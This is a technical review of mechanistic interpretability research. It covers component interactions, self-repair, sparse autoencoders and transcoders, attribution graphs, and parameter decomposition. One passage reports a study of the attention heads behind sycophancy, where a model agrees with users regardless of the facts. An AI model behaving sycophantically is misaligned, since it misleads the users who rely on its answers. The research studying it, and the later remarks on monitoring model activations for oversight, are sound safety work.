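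Because a part's effect can depend on any combination of the others, a full account needs a result for every combination. Each of n parts is either present or removed, so there are 2^n combinations, which Arora and colleagues give as the number of forward passes required. For the 156 components of GPT-2 small, that is about 9 × 10^46 passes. Testing every pair of components would take only 12,090 passes, but testing every pair of its MLP neurons would take 679 million.

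### Equal credit for different mechanisms

Suppose two parts each send the value 1 to a receiver, and removing a part replaces its 1 with 0. The receiver might output the maximum of the two values (an OR), their product (an AND) or their average.

| | Maximum (OR) | Product (AND) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one part | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
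| Effect of removing one part | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. To compute it, we remove every part, restore the parts one at a time, and credit each with the change its return causes, averaged over all possible orders. The part restored first gets 1 under the maximum and 0 under the product, and the other part gets the remainder of the total of 1. Each part comes first in half the orders, so both get one half in either case. The Shapley values are therefore the same for all three mechanisms.

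An AND can be distinguished from an OR by comparing the effects of breaking a working run (noising) and repairing a broken one (denoising). Noising one part at a time finds both parts of an AND, because losing either one stops the output, but it finds neither part of an OR. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring either part of an OR restores the output, while an AND needs both. For two parts, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects, so it loses this distinction. Heimersheim and Nanda compare heads that depend on each other in series to an AND, and backup heads to an OR. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts.

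The sign of an interaction depends on whether we define it by removing parts or by restoring them. If we define it by restoring them, the interaction is −1 for the maximum and 1 for the product. Authors who speak of synergy and redundancy usually mean the version based on restoring, in which synergy is positive and redundancy is negative.

### Why an edge is not an interaction

An edge means that one part reads what another part writes. Neither of the two parts in the table reads the other's output, so there is no edge between them, but they still interact at the receiver.

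The separate effects of two edges can also add up to their joint effect. This is true of the two edges into the output in the earlier example, where components A and B write 2 and −1. These edges don't interact, even though another edge connects A to B.

The components themselves do interact. Their separate effects add up to 0, because both include the route from A through B, but their joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. A chain of purely linear steps can therefore produce an interaction between components. A graph of edges also does not show whether the signals that meet at a receiver add up, substitute for each other or have an effect only together.

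### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit were an early sign of OR-like behaviour in a real model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how well they can hide the importance of the main name movers, whose important interaction is with these backup heads, outside their own group. In GPT-2 small, with a logit difference of 2.57, the separate effects of removing the three main name movers added up to 0.30, and removing all three at once had an effect of 0.28, so the hidden interaction did not show up. When the ablated set also included the backup heads, the joint effect was far from the sum of the separate effects, while the effects for a random set of the same size were roughly additive.

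McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with values from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

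For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would predict, even though later layers might also depend on it. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, which the researchers named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

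*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

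Their toy model shows two ways that removing a part can have no effect. Let the part write x, which is normally u and is 0 when the part is removed, and let the output be x + f, where f comes from later layers. In the first case, f = −x, so the later layers cancel whatever the part writes and the output is always 0. In the second case, f is 0 while the part works and u when it is removed, so the later layers act as a backup and the output is always u.

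### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether compensation also occurs for single heads and on ordinary text. They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens of the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other models. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

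If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across model families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

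Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation alone, because removing a head usually lowers the divisor and so scales up what remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

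Erasing neurons account for another part of the compensation. These neurons normally cancel some of a head's output, so they cancel less when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP block that compensated most offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of tokens.

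Self-repair lowers a component's measured importance under ablation because another component takes over. This backup may also score near zero, since it does little while the first component works. A search that removes components one at a time can then discard both. Rushing and Nanda think this seldom hides the main components, because importance is so unevenly distributed that a component can lose much of its score and still rank near the top. Components that score near the search's threshold are more likely to be wrongly discarded.

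McGrath and colleagues ask which is responsible for an output: the component that acted in the normal run, or the components that take over when it is removed. If we measure contributions, we credit the component that acted. Removing it together with the others can show that the others were available to take over. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching, or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation, to get measurements less affected by this compensation.

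### Interactions between pairs of heads

Several studies from 2026 measured interactions directly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) covers all 36 pairs in which one head is an S-inhibition head and the other is a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head that supplies it. Every interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so each head had less effect once the other was removed. The paper describes this as an AND structure, but a linear chain that passes along a helpful signal also gives a negative interaction, so the sign alone does not show that the S-inhibition heads multiply or gate their inputs.

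The study also found that three of the backup name movers did not become more important when the name movers were missing, although a true substitute should. A fourth changed from harming the task (an effect of −0.36) to helping it (0.24). One of the negative name movers also became helpful.

Two opposite relationships can cancel out in a single interaction score. If two heads act like the maximum on half the prompts and like the product on the other half, their average separate effects are 0.5 each and their average joint effect is 1, so their average interaction is 0, as if their effects added up. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore scores synergy and redundancy separately for the 45 pairs among ten heads of the indirect-object circuit.

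| Pair of head types | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The last row fits the path-patching account, in which duplicate-token and induction heads both pass information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. Three of the ten heads, including two name movers, had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed when patched in pairs.

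There are fewer results for other tasks. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. For one form of sycophancy, the effect of removing ten heads together was 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects. For two others, it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum, so the effects of the same heads can be additive for one behaviour and not for another.

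*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applied the interaction formula to attention heads and selected MLP units in medical language models. In one, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects by 1.806, or 24 percent, which the paper interprets as redundancy. However, if either component alone were enough (an OR), the joint effect would exceed the sum. The shortfall is at least as consistent with heads that feed the MLP units as with heads that duplicate them. No one had repeated the measurement.

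### Fitting a formula to random ablations

With too many combinations to test, one option is to run a random sample and fit a formula that predicts the rest. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used a purely additive formula:

output ≈ b + Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is removed. The weights w_i and the constant b are fitted separately for each prompt.

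For GPT-2 they took 64,512 single weight vectors as the parts and set a random 2.5 percent of them to zero in each of 200,000 trials. For Phi-2, a larger model, the parts were 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors, with 100,000 trials. They then compared the formula's predictions with the results of new random ablations:

| Share of parts removed | Correlation, GPT-2 on short stories | Correlation, Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions |
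|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The additive formula predicts well for GPT-2 and moderately for Phi-2, where a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half the variance unexplained. Interactions may not account for all of it, because the Phi-2 fit had fewer than two trials per weight and so must contain some estimation error.

The additive formula can correlate highly with the true outputs even when interactions are common. If we fit it to all four combinations in either the OR or the AND example, its predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs. Small ablations also rarely test backups. When 2.5 percent of the parts are removed, both members of any given pair are missing in only about one trial in 1,600. The formula can therefore predict the effects of small, scattered ablations well and still be wrong about what happens when a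 name mover and its backup are both removed.

The fitted weights improve on separate ablations because they measure a part's average effect while other parts are also missing. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Shah and colleagues removed 5 percent of the parts at a time. Predictions from the fitted weights correlated with the results at 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions from single ablations.

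Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, add terms for interactions. They write the output with a set S of parts present as

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

where T runs over all sets of parts and |S∩T| is the number of parts that S and T share. For the OR, the coefficient F is −¼ for each single part and −¼ for the pair. For the AND, it is −¼ for each single part and +¼ for the pair. Only the pair's coefficient (and the constant) differs. An additive fit has no term for the pair, and the Shapley value uses only coefficients of sets with an odd number of members, so neither method's scores for the two parts can distinguish the OR from the AND.

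ProxySPEX avoids running all 2^n combinations by fitting decision trees to a random sample of them and computing the coefficients from the trees. This works best when a large interaction among several parts comes with sizeable coefficients for smaller subsets of those parts. Butler and colleagues observed that pattern for words and image patches in a model's input.

They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, working on the 96 heads of three neighbouring layers at a time. For 5,000 random sets of heads, they measured accuracy on 120 history questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They used the fitted formula to decide which heads to keep. The resulting models did better on the remaining 111 questions than models pruned with an additive fit, so the interaction terms were useful.

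Interactions, especially those within a layer, made up a larger share of the formula in the last three layers than in the first three. The ablation procedure may have produced some of them. When Butler and colleagues removed heads, they scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. A head's output then depends on how many other heads in its layer remain, even if the heads do not otherwise interact. But they applied this scaling at every depth, so it does not readily explain the increase in the later layers.

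### Logic gates in circuits

Searches can also classify the edges that enter each receiver. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute additively. They search for a circuit once by breaking working runs and once by repairing broken ones. Edges found only by breaking belong to AND gates, edges found only by repairing belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

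They checked the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that enter the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The gates help explain why the order of testing can change the circuit that ACDC finds. When an OR gate has two edges, ACDC discards the first one it tests because removing it does no harm. It then keeps the other, which has become essential. A method that estimates each edge's effect from a gradient may miss both edges.

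A circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so a small, faithful circuit tends to leave out the backups. Removing a circuit disables the behaviour only if the circuit contains every edge of each OR gate. When Chen and colleagues combined the two searches, removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by breaking alone. Repeated searches also gave more consistent results. However, the combined circuits were no more faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

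In the indirect-object circuit, edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, and edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. This fits the idea that an OR links substitutes and an AND links different steps that the model needs together. The counts of each type are less informative because they depended on the search method. A greedy search found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while a method that learns a mask found many more ADDER edges.

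The labels also depend on the threshold for counting an effect. Suppose a head writes 1 and a backup writes 0.7 only when the head is broken. Breaking the head lowers the output by 0.3, while repairing it in a run where both are broken raises the output by 1. With a threshold of 0.2, both searches find the head's edge, so its label is ADDER, but at 0.5 only the repairing search finds it, and the label becomes OR.

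## Replacement models and graphs of learned features

Finding that two heads or two neurons interact explains little if each does several unrelated jobs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a well-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have looked for new units that each represent one thing.

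### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. With two neurons and three concepts, the directions could be

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron helps represent all three concepts and the second helps represent two, so neither has a single meaning. The concepts are still recoverable. If only A is present, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero picks out A. If A and B are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each concept halves the other's dot product. Superposition works best when few concepts are present at once. Cammarata now disputes that superposition explains the classic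 examples, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that researchers can study a language model's own neurons directly.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover the overlapping directions. It takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of feature activations f, and rebuilds x from them:

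f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. An SAE has far more features than x has entries, but only a few are active on any token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the example above, an SAE with three features could learn A, B and C. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

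Marks and colleagues took the first step from single features to circuits in 2024 with sparse feature circuits. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks. They estimated each feature's causal effect with attribution patching or integrated gradients, and kept the features and edges whose estimated effects passed a threshold. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, they treated the reconstruction error, x − x̂, as a separate node. For subject-verb agreement, their circuits contained features that detect whether the subject is plural and features that promote a matching verb.

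An SAE decomposes the result of a computation but not the computation itself, so an edge between two SAE features often runs through an MLP block, where a gradient is only a local approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) consider SAEs a poor fit for circuits for this reason.

Turner and colleagues replace an MLP block with a transcoder, which has almost the same form as an SAE but predicts the block's output from the block's input. If attention and normalisation are held fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the one that sets each feature's activation, so the input to a feature is a linear function of the activations of earlier features.

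### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features produced one output on one prompt, and how they influenced each other. Its construction in *Circuit Tracing* begins with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

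Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the feature activations and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
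|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graphs. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features of the first layer. This can be misleading, because the original model may actually compute in those steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features go on to reinforce each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

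Replacing the output of every MLP block with the transcoder's output gives the replacement model. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easiest predictions.

A replacement model that matches the original on only half the prompts is not accurate enough to explain a particular output, so the next step is to adapt it to a single prompt. This requires running the original model on that prompt and recording its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and true MLP outputs y^ℓ. The resulting local replacement model keeps the patterns and divisors fixed and adds the error, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, to each predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ. It therefore reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. This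 agreement is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a badly trained one would also match after larger corrections.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error nodes for the missing parts, and output logits. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge is

edge(s → t) = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_st is the sum over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. An edge in this graph can therefore pass through several heads, unlike the edges between components described earlier, but it never passes through another feature. Adding up the edges that enter a feature gives exactly the number that the feature compares with its threshold. If, to take invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from Texas features, 1.5 from features about capitals, −0.5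 from others and 0.4 from error nodes, its input is 4.4.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes. With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output and removes about 90 percent of the nodes.

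Hundreds of nodes may remain, many with similar meanings. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes", and the simple diagrams in their papers show these groups.

### How much of the graph is error

An error node has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. Two scores measure how much this limits the graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

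Suppose that a logit gets all its input from feature B, that B gets 80 percent of its input from feature A, and that A gets 80 percent from a token. The rest comes from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the completeness score is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.87

Long chains lower the replacement score because each step adds error. On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for the 18-layer model:

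| Transcoder with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types of transcoder account for about the same share of each node's input, but paths are shorter with cross-layer transcoders, so much more of the influence can be traced back to the tokens. Switching to cross-layer transcoders also brought the largest improvement across the test prompts.

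Pruning reduces completeness further, because removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the default, lowered the score to 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have produced the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have used a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

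The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", and this group and the Texas features both promote "say Austin". The shortcut links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

The researchers tested these links in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. They had finalized the labels and groups before looking at the results.

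| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Texas and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, Texas barely changes | |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a separate graph for the same question about Oakland. The swap is the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because there would be no reason to expect Sacramento if the model had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, although some needed a stronger injection.

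Inhibiting "Dallas" is less informative about the shortcut because it weakens both routes. The tests also concern groups of features, so they do not confirm individual edges between features, and they do not show that the model usually recalls capitals this way. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as successes and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

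### Explaining a substitute

A serious objection to attribution graphs is that they describe the replacement model, which has its own weights and errors and may reach the same output as the original network through a different computation. A transcoder's features are new components trained to imitate the network, whereas weight decomposition divides the network's own matrices.

The errors can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted into a single layer usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, a model refused a request for malware disguised by scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

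Matching the model's output more closely does not necessarily give a better graph. Researchers from five organisations tested variants of the method in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. When they trained GPT-2's transcoders further to match the model's predictions, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The replacement model may also organise a computation differently from the original model. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoders break this structure into separate features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Each feature may be accurate on the prompts that activate it, but the graph omits the rule that connects the features.

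One can answer the objection by treating the graph as a hypothesis and testing it on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with 95. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, giving 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92. These results support the claim that the model computes the final digit separately more strongly than they support the graph's exact account of that computation.

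In a broader check on 20 prompts, they also ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. This correlation compares only sizes, so it doesn't test whether each influence in the graph has the right sign.

Some agreement between the graph and such tests is automatic. The researchers compute the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and keep the attention patterns frozen. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another comes from the same arithmetic as the edge between them. Only later effects, especially the change in the model's output, can contradict the graph. In many case studies, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

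A stricter check made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable about a feature's effects over the next few layers, but the long chains that make them interesting need to be tested separately.

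Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2's year-completion task, whose circuit researchers already knew.

### Why a head looked where it did

Like the path expansion, an attribution graph does not explain the attention patterns it uses. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name. It does not show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word, and choosing where to attend is the essential step in induction.

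Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If SAEs express both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i^T W_QK v_j) + terms with biases and errors

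Here a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the position that attends, b_j and v_j are those of a feature at the position it may attend to, and W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. This is the QK circuit from the path expansion, with features in place of tokens. If a_i = 2, b_j = 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole contribution, so each term is an AND interaction.

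A second quantity connects the scores to the graph. For an edge from feature s at position j to feature t at position i, the share that head h carries is

loading_h = a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV^h v_s) A^h_ij

The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But they gave up transcoders to do this, so edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

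On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried the name responded at the earlier position both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

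The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism for answering questions such as whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and another set did so when they clashed. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

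Query-key attribution explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how the softmax weighs the scores at different positions against each other. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the score of another, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand. Errors in the SAEs also remain a problem. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method showed that heads attend to options with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model determined which option was correct.

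Later work has looked for simpler units on both sides of the product. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces of the queries and keys in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B and divides the attention scores among them. OpenMOSS's public tool on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, adds query-key tracing to attribution graphs.

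### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph describes one run, so it can show how a model computes 36 + 59 but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The transcoder's virtual weights might show the general method. The virtual weight V_st from a source feature s to a target feature t is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors in the layers between them.

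As in Turner and colleagues' tiny model, size is a poor guide, and many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with

corrected weight = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over text. The correction removes many unrelated connections, but it also makes some tiny weights look important because their features are often active together.

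The correction also fails for suppression. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight between them is zero. Graphs for single prompts also miss suppression because they show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

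The uncorrected weights were easier to interpret on a narrow task. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, most connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both fed features for numbers ending in 5.

### The change of priorities in 2026

Attribution graphs were part of a longer programme at Anthropic to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, 2026 that the team's focus had moved to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team judged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year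 earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also gives reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the graphs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their activations has become more urgent. After incidents of unwanted behaviour, researchers also need to investigate what the model was representing when it acted. Both tasks often require a reliable answer about one internal state, which a researcher may be able to get without tracing every step that produced it.

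## Decomposing the weights themselves

An attribution graph traces the features of a second network trained to imitate the first. Parameter decomposition avoids this substitute by splitting the model's own weights into pieces that add up to them:

weights = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There are endless ways to split a model's weights into pieces, so researchers look for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces on any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aim with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. One piece of the weights should hold that fact, even though the fact may depend on many neurons in several layers. Removing that piece should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

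The method requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that as few pieces as possible be needed to process each input, and that each piece be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. The simplicity requirement rules out a single piece containing the whole network, which would meet the other two requirements.

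### Known mechanisms in toy networks

The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (January 2025), repeats three steps:

1. Run the original network on some inputs and estimate from gradients how much each piece matters for each output.
2. Add up only the highest-scoring pieces and run the network again with this sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the pieces so that the second run comes closer to the original output, all the pieces together come closer to the original weights, and the pieces in use have lower rank.

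Braun and colleagues tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network passes five input features through two dimensions, and each column of its weight matrix handles one feature. Standard matrix factorisations find at most two pieces in such a matrix, because its rank is two. The new method found all five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, and did nearly as well (0.996) with 40 features in ten dimensions. The pieces were too short by about 11 percent in the first network and 7 percent in the second.

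Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a piece for each function, although some pieces also computed part of a second function. Removing half the pieces did little harm as long as those for the active inputs stayed. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the pieces correctly spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

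The method was impractical for larger networks. Every piece has as many entries as the network has weights, so 10,000 pieces of a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The method also required choosing the number of active pieces in advance, and it relied on gradients, which can be inaccurate measures of importance, as they are when attention is saturated.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used smaller pieces and dropped the gradient estimates. Their method splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

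W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_c^T

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, from the matrix's input and writes one direction, U_c, to its output. For a 768-by-768 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance, g, for each input. It is 0 if removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged, and 1 if the subcomponent must be kept. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict g. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalises both changes in the output and high values of g. The predicted g can therefore stay low only if removing the subcomponent changes the output little.

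This method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where its predecessor had failed. But a mechanism that spans two layers now appears as several subcomponents. Researchers must group these afterward, and in the toy networks they already knew the right groups.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. They started with a two-layer model, with one attention head per layer, that finds the token that followed an earlier marker. The decomposition showed the two steps of an induction head. The query and key matrices of both layers and the first layer's value matrix used one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to output. The decomposed model's outputs almost exactly matched the original's, but its first-layer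 attention patterns differed, with a KL divergence of 0.385. Some of this difference may come from positions that don't affect the answer.

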